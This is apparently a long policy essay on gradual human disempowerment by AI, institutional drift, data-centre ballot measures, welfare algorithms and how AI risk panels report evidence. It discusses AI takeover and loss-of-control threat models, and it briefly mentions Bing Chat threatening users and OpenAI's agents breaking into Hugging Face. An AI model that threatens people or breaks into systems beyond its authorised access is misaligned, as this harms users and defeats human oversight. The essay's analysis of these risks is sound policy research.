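| | Little discretion | Much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong veto** | Layering | Drift |
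| **Weak veto** | Displacement | Conversion |

If opponents can block repeal and the rules leave no room for interpretation, reformers have to add something new. If opponents have little power to block repeal, reformers can replace clear rules, but when the rules are vague it's often easiest to keep them and use them differently.

Drift is the most important form of institutional change for gradual disempowerment because a veto offers so little protection against it. A veto can stop a legislature from passing a bill, but it can't make anyone update an old rule or pay to enforce it. It can even contribute to drift by blocking a reform that would have restored the rule's original effect.

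Quiet change is therefore easiest where people have a lot of discretion, whether the veto is strong or weak. In drift and conversion nobody rewrites the law, so journalists have no vote to report and campaigners have none to contest. Layering leaves a public record, though each addition can look harmless. Displacement is the easiest to notice, at least when it happens quickly.

Suppose, as an example of drift, that a law requires an official to decide every claim for disability benefit. The agency buys an AI system that drafts the decisions, claims triple, and nobody hires more officials, so each official now approves a draft a minute. Opponents of automation could defeat any bill to abolish human decisions, but no one needs such a bill, because the AI system already decides most claims in practice. If the minister instead announced that approving a batch of a thousand drafts counts as "deciding"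 them, that would be conversion. An analyst who only read new laws would miss both changes, and would learn more by checking how often officials overrule the system.

Mahoney and Thelen also write that institutions can change as a by-product of a struggle in which nobody sought that outcome. This fits the claim that nobody has to plan disempowerment or mean harm for it to happen. But their theory doesn't imply that slow change takes influence away from the public. In two of their examples, gradual change made an institution more responsive to people who had previously had little say. The US Congress made its equal employment commission weak in 1964, more or less on purpose, and officials, civil rights groups and judges then turned the law into one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. In Britain, successive governments limited the powers of the House of Lords, added members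 appointed for life and removed most of the hereditary ones, without abolishing the House.

Their theory treats rules as something rival groups constantly fight over. So it supports the half of the shared premise that says institutions can change profoundly while their rules look the same, but gives much less support to the half that says nobody would resist effectively.

### Five ways society could push back

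Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, attacks that second half directly. A researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, he objects that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. In his view they include feedback that makes the harm worse and leave out feedback that would slow it. He describes several social processes that could send AI's development in a different direction:

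- **Competing interpretations.** People act on what they believe a technology is doing. A healthy bank can fail because its customers think it is failing and withdraw their money. Similarly, workers who blame AI for layoffs may organise against it even if bad management was the real cause.
- **Mobilisation and counter-mobilisation.** People who lose jobs or autonomy could form a resistance movement. People whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry could form an "AI-loyalist" bloc to defend it.
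- **Lock-in**, a state in which an early choice has become too costly to reverse. Britain settled a dispute over the width of its railway tracks with the Gauge Act of 1846. Jedlička expects early decisions about how to train AI models, and whether to let anyone download them, to have similarly lasting effects.
- **Divergence between countries.** The European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI in different ways, so he thinks a single worldwide slide is unlikely.
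- **Attachment or resistance to AI.** In a study he cites, children bonded within days with robots designed for touch and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. Other people may resent a machine that seems to limit their freedom and push back against it, which psychologists call reactance.

Together, these processes could lead to what Jedlička calls a "social singularity", a sudden break in social life that people cause by expecting extremely powerful AI, possibly before anyone has built it. If enough people expect disaster, their reaction might prevent it.

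But only some of the five would reliably slow disempowerment. Attachment could speed it up, since people who love their AI companions may oppose restrictions on them. Lock-in preserves whatever arrangement comes first, even if it gives people little say. Divergence protects people only if countries that keep humans in charge can afford to do so, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that the most powerful economies might be the ones whose citizens have lost the most influence.

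Jedlička's main argument, which he makes convincingly, is that the future has more branches than the gradual scenarios show. This doesn't show that disempowerment won't happen, and he accepts that events could go either way. But he overstates how much his opponents neglect resistance and recovery. The line for accumulating risk on Kasirzadeh's chart zigzags to allow for local recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues explain why they expect protest to lose its force. The two sides mostly disagree about whether opposition would work.

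### From the Luddites to the data-centre votes

The historical precedents support Jedlička's case less than he suggests. In 1811 and 1812 the Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines that threatened their livelihoods, and from 1830 farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots. These revolts show that people don't always accept disruptive technology quietly. But he concedes that their direct impact was "often short-lived", and Britain went on mechanising despite the resistance, as the gradual scenarios would predict.

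His example of the printing press has a different problem. Printing helped spread the ideas of the Reformation and plausibly contributed to the wars that followed, so a new technology can help cause violent upheaval. But the combatants weren't fighting to get rid of printing, and it survived the wars. He adds that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order and delay change for decades.

A better test came on 3 November 2026, when Americans voted on data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI and other internet services. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 local measures in ten states, 40 of which went in favour of new limits or requirements. According to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), 77% of voters rejected data-centre development, and more than half of the measures came from citizens' petitions rather than elected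 officials. The campaign group Data Center Resistance estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1. That figure may be too high, but the industry's spending clearly did not get it the result it wanted.

The issue reached statewide races too. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". The governor-elect of Texas wants an immediate moratorium. Jedlička predicted this kind of mobilisation, and it happened while the data centres were still being built.

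It's less clear how much the votes will change. Some measures are strict. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) describes a ten-year ban in Kansas on facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, which only another public vote can lift. But according to National Law Review, many measures apply only above a certain size, often 25 megawatts of electrical demand, or for a limited time, such as 180 days. State law often protects projects that already have approval. The limits may even enrich the companies that built first, by making new sites scarcer and existing ones more valuable.

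Figures on earlier opposition suggest different levels of impact. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed just three developments, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, or about 6% of the 38 gigawatts that companies expected to open by 2027. By contrast, Mother Jones' *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025) cites the tracking project Data Center Watch, which found that local opposition blocked eight projects and delayed nine between March and June 2025, together worth $98 billion. The second count covers every kind of opposition and includes projects that may open later. Its author warns that a building boom and more media coverage may explain part of the increase over earlier months.

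The one town that voted the other way shows how resistance can fail. Thornton and Ford, in *Only one town out of dozens voted in favor of data centres*, report that construction in Harwood, North Dakota, began less than a month after residents learned of the project. When opponents put an extra hurdle for industrial projects on the ballot, the mayor and the chamber of commerce campaigned against it, and a councilman warned that the developer might detach the site from the town and take the tax revenue with it. About three-quarters of voters rejected the measure. Within a year, the town had a financial reason to side with the data centre, an incentive that Kulveit and colleagues expect whole states to acquire.

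Most voters were also objecting to things they could see or would pay for, such as higher electricity bills, water use and pollution. Some campaigners did want a say in what companies build near them, which is closer to the concern behind gradual disempowerment. But AI can slowly take over decisions in courts, tax offices and hiring departments without needing a building permit that the people affected could oppose. The votes are good evidence that the public can mobilise quickly against AI's visible effects, but only weak evidence that it would do so against a change in who makes decisions.

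### Would strikes and protests still work?

Defenders of the gradual scenarios can also reply that past movements had leverage that AI may take away. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. If AI can do their jobs, the employer can wait or replace them for good. Governments have had to be careful with protesters partly because soldiers and police officers come from the same population and may refuse to fire on them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that automated surveillance and weapons could remove that check, and that a state might predict unrest and stop it before it spreads. On this view, the Luddites lost even though the economy still depended on people like them, so later movements would have less chance.

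The best comparison for gradual scenarios is with states that live off oil. A government with enough oil money doesn't need to tax its citizens, so it has less need to listen to them, and it can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. But Norway became rich from oil and stayed a democracy, probably because it already had strong democratic institutions. Countries with similar institutions might likewise keep them when AI becomes the main source of revenue. The comparison is also imperfect because oil revenue replaces only taxes, whereas AI could replace a government's clerks and soldiers as well.

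Jedlička points out that many of the workers whom AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were. That advantage would disappear if employers no longer needed their skills. Workers who win legal protections while they still have bargaining power may keep those protections after they lose that power, especially where many groups can veto repeal. But as the theory of drift suggests, someone would still have to enforce them.

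### Drift in American welfare systems

Quiet change has already occurred on a small scale. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) used court records, audits, budgets and news reports to trace six state and county systems that help run benefits and social services. It recorded six features of each system at two or three points in time, including how well appeals worked, where humans came into the process, and who bore the cost of mistakes. The state pays when a system mistakenly offers someone extra help, but recipients bear the cost when it wrongly labels them fraudsters and stops their benefits.

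Three of the six systems moved towards controlling recipients and away from supporting them. In 2020, New York's labour department introduced AI fraud detection for unemployment benefits as an emergency measure, then made it permanent and extended it to another programme. People could still appeal, but appeals became harder in practice, partly because the department could find someone guilty of fraud without proving intent. The state's auditors criticised the department but had no power to compel a change. A bill on the subject passed one house of the legislature but never got a vote in the other. The New York case closely matches the theory of drift, since officials had wide discretion and opponents could block reform.

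Dedyaev attributes the direction of change to what politicians can count. New York's department advertised over $36 billion in "prevented fraud", though it couldn't document the figure when auditors asked. It is much harder to take credit for a family that never became homeless. Budget pressure therefore tends to favour catching fraudsters over helping people, even if nobody decides that it should.

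Michigan's case shows how much time and money it can take to undo such a change. In 2013 a single administrative decision switched on MiDAS, a system that could accuse people of unemployment fraud without human involvement. Within a few years it had falsely accused roughly 40,000 people. Dedyaev counts nine years of lawsuits and new laws before a $20 million settlement in 2024. That count somewhat exaggerates how hard it was to turn the system off, because the study dates the automated accusations to 2013–2015. Much of the later effort apparently went into winning compensation and changing the law. Still, victims waited many years for redress they would not have needed if the system had been designed differently.

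Two cases suggest that institutions can resist drift if someone builds in protection early. Los Angeles County used similar predictions to find people at risk of homelessness, and over four years none of the six features moved towards control. The system could only suggest people to help, staff used their own judgement, and outside researchers tested the results. In Washington State, legislators twice strengthened the supportive purpose of a system for young people leaving foster care, through the ordinary legislative process and at fairly low cost.

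The study can't show how common drift is, because Dedyaev chose each case to illustrate part of the explanation and was the only person who coded them. Records are also most detailed where people fought over a system, so the study may miss the quietest changes, which matter most here. Welfare claimants lost influence to agencies that humans still run, which is very different from humanity losing influence to AI. The study supports one step in the threat model, that routine incentives can change what an institution does while its official purpose stays the same. The later steps, in which the losses spread across society and become permanent, remain speculative.

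### A long calm, then perhaps an eruption

Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest or revolution suddenly interrupts them. Revolutions often surprise even their participants, so public calm today is weak evidence of how people will act later.

This makes the two accounts hard to tell apart until people try to reverse the change and either succeed or fail. Both are compatible with ten quiet years. An eruption also has to come before governments can manage without workers, taxpayers and soldiers. After that, it may be as dramatic as Jedlička expects and still achieve nothing.

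The probability that a country misses every opportunity to correct course depends on how independent those opportunities are. Suppose it has five opportunities, with an 80% probability of missing each: an election, a court case, a strike, a regulator's review and an international treaty. The probability of missing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, if they are independent, but 80% if whatever makes the country miss one makes it miss the others too.

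The chances could also depend on what happened before. Each failure might make the next correction harder, or it might anger people and make the next correction more likely. The following numbers are invented:

| Assumption | Chance of missing each opportunity | Chance of missing all five |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80% every time | 33% |
| Fully correlated | 80% every time | 80% |
| Each failure makes the next more likely | 80%, 85%, 90%, 95%, 99% | 58% |
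| Each failure provokes more opposition | 80%, 70%, 60%, 50%, 40% | 7% |

The first opportunity looks the same in every row, but the final figure ranges from 7% to 80%. Kulveit and colleagues in effect argue for the second or third row, because the same companies could use their wealth to influence the election, the regulator and the press. Jedlička's backlash belongs in the last row, and divergence between countries makes it less likely that every country fails for the same reason. The welfare cases don't show which row is right, because in New York the audit and the bill both failed, while in Michigan a legal settlement, new legislation and a court victory followed one another. The sceptics and concerned experts in the forecasting study also disagreed about how well society would respond, so asking them for a probability would mostly reproduce that disagreement.

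### Observations that would favour each side

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from that of labour and capital, the share of major business decisions that AI mostly makes, and the complexity of new laws, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand them. These measures would show how far AI has spread. They wouldn't show on their own whether people had lost influence, since a company could automate most of its work and still have to obey its customers and regulators. The number of protests isn't enough either, because the two sides disagree about whether protests work. It is more informative to look at what happens after people object:

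| What to watch | Would favour gradual disempowerment | Would favour Jedlička's critique |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' bargaining power | Pay falls as a share of GDP, and strikes over automation stop winning concessions | Pay keeps its share, or strikes win limits that employers respect |
| Data centres | Companies open the planned capacity on time, in other towns if necessary | Local opposition leaves national capacity far below plan |
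| Officials who use AI advice | They almost never overrule it, although the law says that they decide | They overrule it regularly, and agencies publish how often |
| Harmful government systems | Agencies back down only after years in court | Agencies correct them through ordinary management |
| Differences between countries | Countries with strict AI rules relax them to keep up with rivals | Strict rules last, and the countries that have them still prosper |

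A few such observations already exist. Dedyaev specified in advance that an easy correction through ordinary management would count against the study's argument, and found none among the six systems. Evidence on the other side comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which publishes how often its child-welfare staff reject the computer's recommendation. The staff's role remained stable over nine years.

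The data-centre test should produce a result first, because companies expect to open those 38 gigawatts by 2027. If they fall short, analysts will have to separate the effect of local opposition from that of other causes, such as slow grid connections or a shortage of chips.

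## Reporting the findings to decision-makers

Ministers usually read a finding about AI after someone has cut it from a hundred pages to a sentence. A sentence like "AI voice cloning is making fraud worse" doesn't alone help a minister choose between delaying bank payments and regulating AI developers. The minister also needs to know how good the evidence is, when researchers collected it, whether other experts disagree, and which of the two choices it affects. A short report can include all of this if its writers agree beforehand on how to express it.

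### Two reports written for governments

Governments asked for both of the main international reports on AI but gave them different scopes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, covers only "emerging risks", which arise from the most capable general-purpose systems. Partly to complement the UN panel's work, it leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had included. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel's 40 members a wider remit, which includes AI's opportunities as well as its risks but excludes its military uses.

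| | International AI Safety Report 2026 | UN panel's preliminary report |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The 2023 summit at Bletchley Park | A General Assembly resolution of August 2025 |
| Authors | Over 30 writers, led by Bengio | 40 members serving in a personal capacity |
| Role of governments | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Appoint the members and hear from the co-chairs up to twice a year |
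| Disagreement | Contributors may differ, and the chair has final responsibility | Members broadly agree but needn't endorse every point |
| Policy | No specific recommendations | "Policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" |

The UN panel had the more formal selection process. The Inquirer reports that three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for its 40 places. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and all must declare conflicts of interest. The UN General Assembly created the panel without a vote, but it voted on the members in February 2026, according to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington. The American representative complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen them and refused to "cede authority over AI" to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. The panel nonetheless has two American members and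 two Chinese members.

Governments and international organisations nominated advisers, who gave technical feedback on the international report. The writers decided what to do with that feedback. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also reviewed the draft, but had no control over the final text.

Neither group lets governments edit its conclusions, but the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, does. Bommasani describes how governments go through its summary for policymakers line by line, while the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science. The full process is slow, and the IPCC has produced only six assessments since 1988. But a government that has approved every line can't easily disown the findings later. The UN's AI panel published its report less than four months after its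 first meeting, and no government has had to accept any of it.

The two AI reports do not independently confirm each other. Bengio and two of the international report's senior advisers sit on the UN panel, and the panel cites the international report for several of its claims.

Both reports also went out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025, and the UN panel's figures run to May 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face within two weeks of the UN report's release. The panel plans shorter briefs on urgent topics, but its next annual report will come only in time for a UN meeting in May 2027.

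### How the UN panel marks the strength of its evidence

The United Nations describes the job of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI as "helping distinguish between hype and reality", so readers need to be able to tell the panel's strong findings from its weak ones. The panel conveys the strength of evidence through its wording, its references and a list of seven areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions, rather than through a graded scale. These areas include AI's effects on jobs, its use in biological and chemical attacks, and whether existing AI governance measures work.

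The members often word their claims carefully. They write, for example, that AI developers "reportedly" use AI to generate 75% of their new code. Their economic forecasts range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a scenario in which output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply. But they never define phrases such as "evidence is growing" and "has been linked to", so readers can't know which is meant to be stronger.

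The report can also state a claim more strongly in one place than in another. In one passage, the members treat the difference between American and Danish employment data as evidence that AI has different effects under different institutions. But in their list of gaps, they write that current research allows no clear conclusion about AI's effects on the labour market. Someone who read only the first passage would be too confident in the claim.

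Summaries can also introduce errors. In the body of the report, the members write that roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that had not existed in 1940. In the executive summary this became "over 60% of jobs in 2018", with 1945 as the starting point and no mention of the United States. The mistake is small, but many officials will read only the summary. The panel's website offers the summary in six languages but the full report only in English and French.

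### The climate panel's two scales

IPCC authors use one scale for confidence and another for likelihood. Confidence describes how well supported a finding is. The authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then use both ratings to choose a confidence level from "very low" to "very high". Likelihood describes how probable an outcome is, and each term has a fixed range. These are the main ones:

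| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors can use separate scales for probability and the quality of the evidence. Someone might give a 50% chance both to a fair coin landing heads and to AI escaping human control this century, but could have high confidence only in the coin estimate.

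To see what the scales would add, take the UN panel's finding that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy biological agents, to an extent that remains poorly understood. An assessor using the IPCC's terms might split it into three claims:

- Recent AI models help novices solve written biology problems (medium evidence, high agreement, medium confidence).
- They help novices with laboratory work (limited evidence, medium agreement, low confidence).
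- They make a biological attack substantially more likely (limited evidence, low agreement, very low confidence).

The first rating rests mainly on the computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues and Anthropic's trial of written plans. The second rests on the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, and the third on argument and modelling. Another assessor could fairly choose different ratings, but the two assessors could then discuss which study or step they disagreed about. That discussion would be much harder with the phrase "progressively lowering".

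The laboratory trial's estimate for a typical task could also be converted into a likelihood. The estimate was a ratio of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, where 1 means no effect. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the estimate is ln 1.42, or 0.35, with a standard deviation of about 0.32. That puts it about 1.1 standard deviations above no effect, which gives roughly an 86% chance that AI helped at all. In the IPCC's terms, that is "likely" but not "very likely".

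The IPCC generally reserves likelihood terms for findings in which it has high confidence. For a finding based on a single trial of models from mid-2025, it would probably report only the confidence level. "Likely" covers everything from 66% to 100%, so it helps to print the number beside the word.

### What a consensus leaves out

Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the UN panel, explained its cautious approach at the launch press conference. She called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to a UN transcript. She said that when 40 scientists have to agree, they "build toward the center" rather than drift towards the most alarming claim, and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. The National also reports her saying that the panel included a finding only if it had broad scientific consensus.

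Ressa also called the report "the minimum we all agree on", which is a stronger claim than the members made. They wrote in their disclaimer that the report represents a broad consensus and that no member is expected to endorse every point. An official should go by the disclaimer, since the members put their names to it.

Consensus protects the panel's credibility. A government can dismiss one alarmed scientist more easily than a finding that people from 37 countries, including the United States and China, broadly accept. Agreement across political divides also makes it less likely that the finding reflects one country's interests.

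The drawback is that negotiation can remove claims at both extremes. Ressa's "floor" suggests that the true risks are at least as bad as the report describes, but some members may think certain risks are smaller, and moving the text towards the centre would leave out their views too.

A consensus can also hide wide disagreement behind a phrase everyone accepts. Suppose 30 of the panel's 40 members put the chance of some catastrophe at 0.1%, and the other ten put it at 8%. All 40 could sign a sentence calling it "very unlikely", which covers anything up to 10%. But a minister would want to know that the average estimate is about 2%, 20 times what most members believe, and that a quarter of the panel thinks the risk is 80 times higher than the rest do.

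Bommasani cites a similar criticism of the IPCC, that by seeking consensus it favours expected outcomes with numerical estimates and may play down more extreme ones. He notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so the problem could be worse for AI.

Authors can report an extreme outcome without agreeing that it is probable. In its 2021 report, the IPCC gave a likely range of roughly 0.6 to 1 metre for sea-level rise by 2100 under very high emissions. It added, with low confidence, that it couldn't rule out a rise approaching 2 metres, because scientists don't understand ice sheets well enough. Someone designing a sea wall needs both the likely range and the higher figure. An AI panel could report loss of control the same way, giving its central view and then the worse outcomes it can't exclude.

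Bengio and colleagues present both sides of some disagreements. For instance, they report that some economists expect new jobs to offset the losses, while others think automation could greatly reduce employment and wages. This preserves more of the range of opinion, but it also relies more on the chair to judge which views deserve space, and Bengio, the chair, has strong views.

#### The proposal for NeurIPS

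In 2025 Bommasani argued that nobody was building a scientific consensus on AI policy and that the NeurIPS conference should do it. He considers the international report the best synthesis of existing evidence, but thinks forming a consensus is a different job that needs repeated discussion among many researchers. He proposed that NeurIPS set up a standing working group, try a special track for papers that help build consensus, and hold debates with surveys before and after the conference.

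He would start with fairly technical questions, such as which tests of AI models are reliable enough for regulators to require, and whether a law should cover a model based on how much computing power went into it. Researchers disagree about the second question because computing power is easy to measure but may be a poor guide to danger.

Bommasani expects two main objections. Some researchers will say that a scientific conference should stay out of policy, and others will say that AI researchers are too divided to agree on anything useful. He replies that people who disagree about the size of a risk can still agree on how to measure it. As an example, he cites the broad agreement that the risks of making AI models more open should be judged by marginal risk.

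The proposal predates the UN panel, which now does part of this work. NeurIPS surveys could still show how many researchers hold each view, which a negotiated text can't. But most people at NeurIPS study AI, so a consensus there would be weaker evidence about whether criminals will adopt a tool or whether a law would stop them.

### The EU's qualified alert

Annual reports are too slow for some warnings. Under the European Union's AI Act, a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at European level, or that a model meets the law's criteria for "systemic risk", which bring stricter duties for the developer.

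An alert must set out the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then choose to ask the developer for information, test the model and, if necessary, require the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the market. The provisions on alerts were due to take effect in August 2026, and it is unclear whether the panel has issued any.

"Reason to suspect" is a much lower standard than the broad consensus behind the UN report, but it seems sensible for alerts. A developer might spend some weeks answering questions about a mistaken alert, but failing to send a needed one could leave a dangerous model in use. An alert is also easier to act on than the report, because it concerns a particular model and goes to an office with powers over its developer.

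The panel's usefulness will depend on what evidence it can get. Developers hold most of the relevant evidence, and the experts can't demand it themselves. The experts can ask the Commission to request it from a developer, but the Commission can refuse.

### Honest brokers and issue advocates

Experts can help a minister in several ways. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguishes between a science arbiter, who answers factual questions, an issue advocate, who argues for one policy, and an honest broker, who widens the set of options.

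If the minister asks what to do about cloned voices, an issue advocate might argue that banks should delay large payments. An honest broker would set out that option alongside refunds for victims, duties on AI developers, staff training and doing nothing, with the evidence for each. A science arbiter would answer a narrower question, such as how often listeners mistake a cloned voice for a real one.

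All three roles can be useful, and advocates often know a subject best. The danger is that an advocate will pose as an arbiter by presenting a preferred policy as though the facts required it. To avoid this, both international reports make no recommendations. At the launch of the UN report, a journalist asked why the panel had not called for an international body to check new models before release. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa said that staying out of policy made the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

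The UN panel doesn't follow the rule very strictly. Its members write that legal incentives "are needed" for companies to develop safer systems. They also call a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between AI developers, governments and scientists, which favours the organisation that created the panel. The National described the report as urging governments to cooperate more and invest in technical expertise.

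The people presenting the report went further. The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, told governments "do not wait" and then left the co-chairs to present the findings. In a press release from the United Nations (2026), Ressa warned of risks "to our species". At the press conference, she said she was speaking "not as a panel chair", then appealed to journalists to take the matter to the public if governments failed to act. Announcing a change of role is a good habit, because it lets experts move between roles without misleading anyone.

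Leaving out recommendations isn't enough to make a report the work of an honest broker, who also sets out the policy options. A minister who learns only that AI fraud is growing still needs someone else, usually the government's own advisers, to list the options and explain what the findings imply for each.

### What people send to American regulators

In the United States, anyone can send evidence to a federal agency that is considering a new rule. The agency publishes its proposal, collects written comments in a public file called a docket, and must consider them before it issues the final rule. Agencies also use dockets to ask for information before proposing a rule. Some researchers worry that this process contributes to regulatory capture, in which the regulated industry steers the regulator to its own advantage. AI companies know more about their products than officials do and might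 overwhelm those officials with technical material.

To find out who supplies evidence, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 comments on 40 AI-related dockets. They used an AI model to extract the sources that each comment cited, then compared groups while holding the length of the comments constant:

| Commenter | Sources cited, compared with a business | 95% interval |
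|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 times as many | 1.74–3.32 |
| Civil society group | 2.32 | 1.83–2.95 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 1.29–3.59 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 1.33–2.08 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 0.48–0.79 |

A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, mostly websites. A university comment of the same length would cite nearly ten, and universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate of businesses. This is evidence against the idea that companies use public comments to overwhelm regulators with research. Companies may still influence policy in other ways, since they also lobby, testify to Congress and talk to the press.

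Preprints, which are papers released before peer review, made up 41.9% of the citations to research articles. Different kinds of commenter cited preprints at similar rates once Tran and colleagues allowed for differences between organisations and in comment length. About 43% of the preprints later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, and many of the others were recent and may still do so. Citing preprints makes sense in a field that changes this quickly, but an official should check whether a later version altered the result.

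More than half of the organisations cited their own work at least once. Self-citations were highly concentrated, with 38 organisations making 55% of them. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations or coalitions.

Tran and colleagues found that 40% of the research articles universities cited were the universities' own, compared with 16% for businesses. These figures don't support the statement in the paper's discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research. When businesses did cite themselves, 64% of the citations were to preprints, compared with 38% for universities, a pattern that Tran and colleagues treat as exploratory.

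They also call civil society groups honest brokers because these groups cited many kinds of source, and call businesses issue advocates because they cited fewer. These labels don't follow from the citations, because the data don't record which policies a comment supported. A campaign group could cite 50 varied sources in favour of a single ban. In a study that Tran and colleagues mention, Furnas and colleagues looked at the research cited by congressional committees and by think tanks aligned with each American party. Only 5% of the papers were cited by both sides, so even a thoroughly referenced submission can present one side's selection of the science.

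The number of citations also doesn't measure the quality of the evidence. Tran and colleagues didn't examine why a comment cited a source, which might be to support a claim, attack it or just look scholarly. Their "website" category mixes technical reports with blog posts. They left out supplementary attachments, so a bank that appended its own fraud records might appear to have supplied no evidence. They also excluded more than 10,000 comments shorter than two pages, mostly from individuals, so the figure for individuals covers only those who wrote at least two pages.

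Citation counts can't show influence either, because an agency may cite a comment only to reject it. Many of the dockets also have not led to a rule, so there is no outcome to compare with the comments.

An official reviewing comments will learn more by tracing their citations to the source. If twelve organisations submit comments citing the same preprint, and one of those organisations wrote it, the official has one piece of evidence. How much weight it deserves depends on the study's methods.

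## Deciding how much evidence is enough to act

A minister can read a careful report on an AI risk, agree with all of it, and still not know whether to act. The laboratory trial of novices, for example, was consistent with both no uplift and a large uplift. Officials could cite it to support restricting AI models, screening orders for synthetic DNA, or doing nothing until the next trial. People who disagree about these options often accept the same facts but differ over how strong the evidence must be before a government acts.

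### Evidence before restrictions

Many people want good evidence before governments restrict AI. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in 2024 that lawmakers should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) criticises this view and quotes several of its supporters. In one of the quoted articles, Bommasani and 16 co-authors make the narrower claim that "highly committal" policies need strong evidence of the risk. This leaves room for milder rules on weaker evidence, and they also called for incident reporting and monitoring.

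In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a fuller argument against basing policy on the probability of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither past cases nor a precise model, so their numbers are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

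The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) describes three features that make an intervention "extraordinary": it restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be. An emergency order that banned the release of powerful models because criminals might misuse them would have all three.

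Their best example of a harmful early restriction is encryption. American officials feared that encryption would help criminals hide their communications, so they limited exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and later government decisions reversed the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. The case shows that early restrictions can block something valuable, but we can't judge from one well-chosen example how often they go wrong.

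### Acting on severe risks early

Others argue that waiting for strong evidence is risky when the possible harm is severe. Casper and colleagues think the available evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also tend to study what they can easily measure. Checking whether a chatbot insults an ethnic group is much easier than checking whether it subtly associates that group with worse jobs.

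A good safety record can mislead too. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it exploded during launch, and those successes made it easier to neglect the safety warnings. By contrast, scientists predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led people to look for it.

Scientists usually take more care to avoid reporting a false effect than to avoid missing a real one. In *Mischaracterizing Uncertainty in Environmental-Health Sciences*, Shrader-Frechette considers this sensible in pure science, where nobody's welfare depends on the answer. Research that affects people's welfare may call for a different balance. A toxicologist who waits for near-certainty before calling a chemical harmful is less likely to report a false effect, but people may go on breathing the chemical in the meantime.

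Governments also need time to prepare. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that building the capacity to govern transformative AI will take years, so society can't wait until the technology exists to start. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the journalist Derek Thompson goes further and thinks AI's unpredictable new abilities justify rules that stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

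A precaution against one severe risk can make another worse. If governments let only a few companies build powerful AI, they can monitor those companies more easily, but the companies gain power over everyone else. The Delphi panel rated centralisation of power among the risks most likely to cause a catastrophe, so an official who worries about extreme outcomes could reasonably oppose this restriction.

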